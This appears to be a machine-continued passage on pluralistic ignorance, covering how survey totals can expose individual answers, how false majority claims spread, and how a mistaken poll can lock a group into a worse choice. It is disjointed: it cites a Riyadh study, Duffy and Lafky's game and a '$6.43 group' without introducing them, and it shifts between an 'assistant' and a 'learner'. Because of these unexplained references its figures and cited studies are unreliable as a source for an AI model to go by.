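In a small group, even a total can reveal individual answers. If the office survey found that nineteen of the twenty staff accepted leaving at five, and the head of department was the only objector, she would know that everyone else had accepted it. Repeated surveys can also reveal how someone answered. If sixteen of twenty accept it in May, one person leaves, and fifteen of nineteen accept it in June, the staff can infer that their former colleague probably accepted it.

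An employer could reduce these risks by publishing only that "more than half" accept leaving at five, not breaking the results down by team, and not repeating the survey whenever someone leaves the company. Each precaution also makes the correction less informative. The men in Riyadh saw exact percentages for the people in their room, half of whom they knew. This probably made the figures more convincing, but it would have exposed everyone's answer if a session had been unanimous.

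People can also falsely claim that most others secretly agree with them. Anyone who wants to change a rule has a reason to do this, and pluralistic ignorance makes the claim hard to disprove. Someone who acts on a false claim may lose heavily, like the player in Duffy and Lafky's game who earns $0.75 by choosing Y alone. An assistant that reports private opinion should therefore say how many people answered, what the question was and who holds the answers, and it should refuse to pass on claims that it can't trace.

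An honest estimate can also be wrong, as the list experiments on Putin and Brezhnev suggest, and announcing it could change people's behavior so that it looks right. For example, a $6.43 group in which nine players prefer X and three prefer Y earns about $100 a round if everyone chooses X. If a mistaken poll convinces the players that most prefer Y, and they all expect one another to switch, everyone chooses Y and the group earns about $85. The nine who prefer X are then in the same position as the stuck groups, because none of them can gain by switching back alone. An observer who saw only their choices would think the poll had been right.

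A retraction might not bring them back. The learner should therefore announce a majority only if the whole margin of error lies on one side of 50%, and it should repeat the confidential survey after behaviour changes. With an estimate of 60% give or take 12 points, for example, the learner would have reason to ask more people before telling the office anything.
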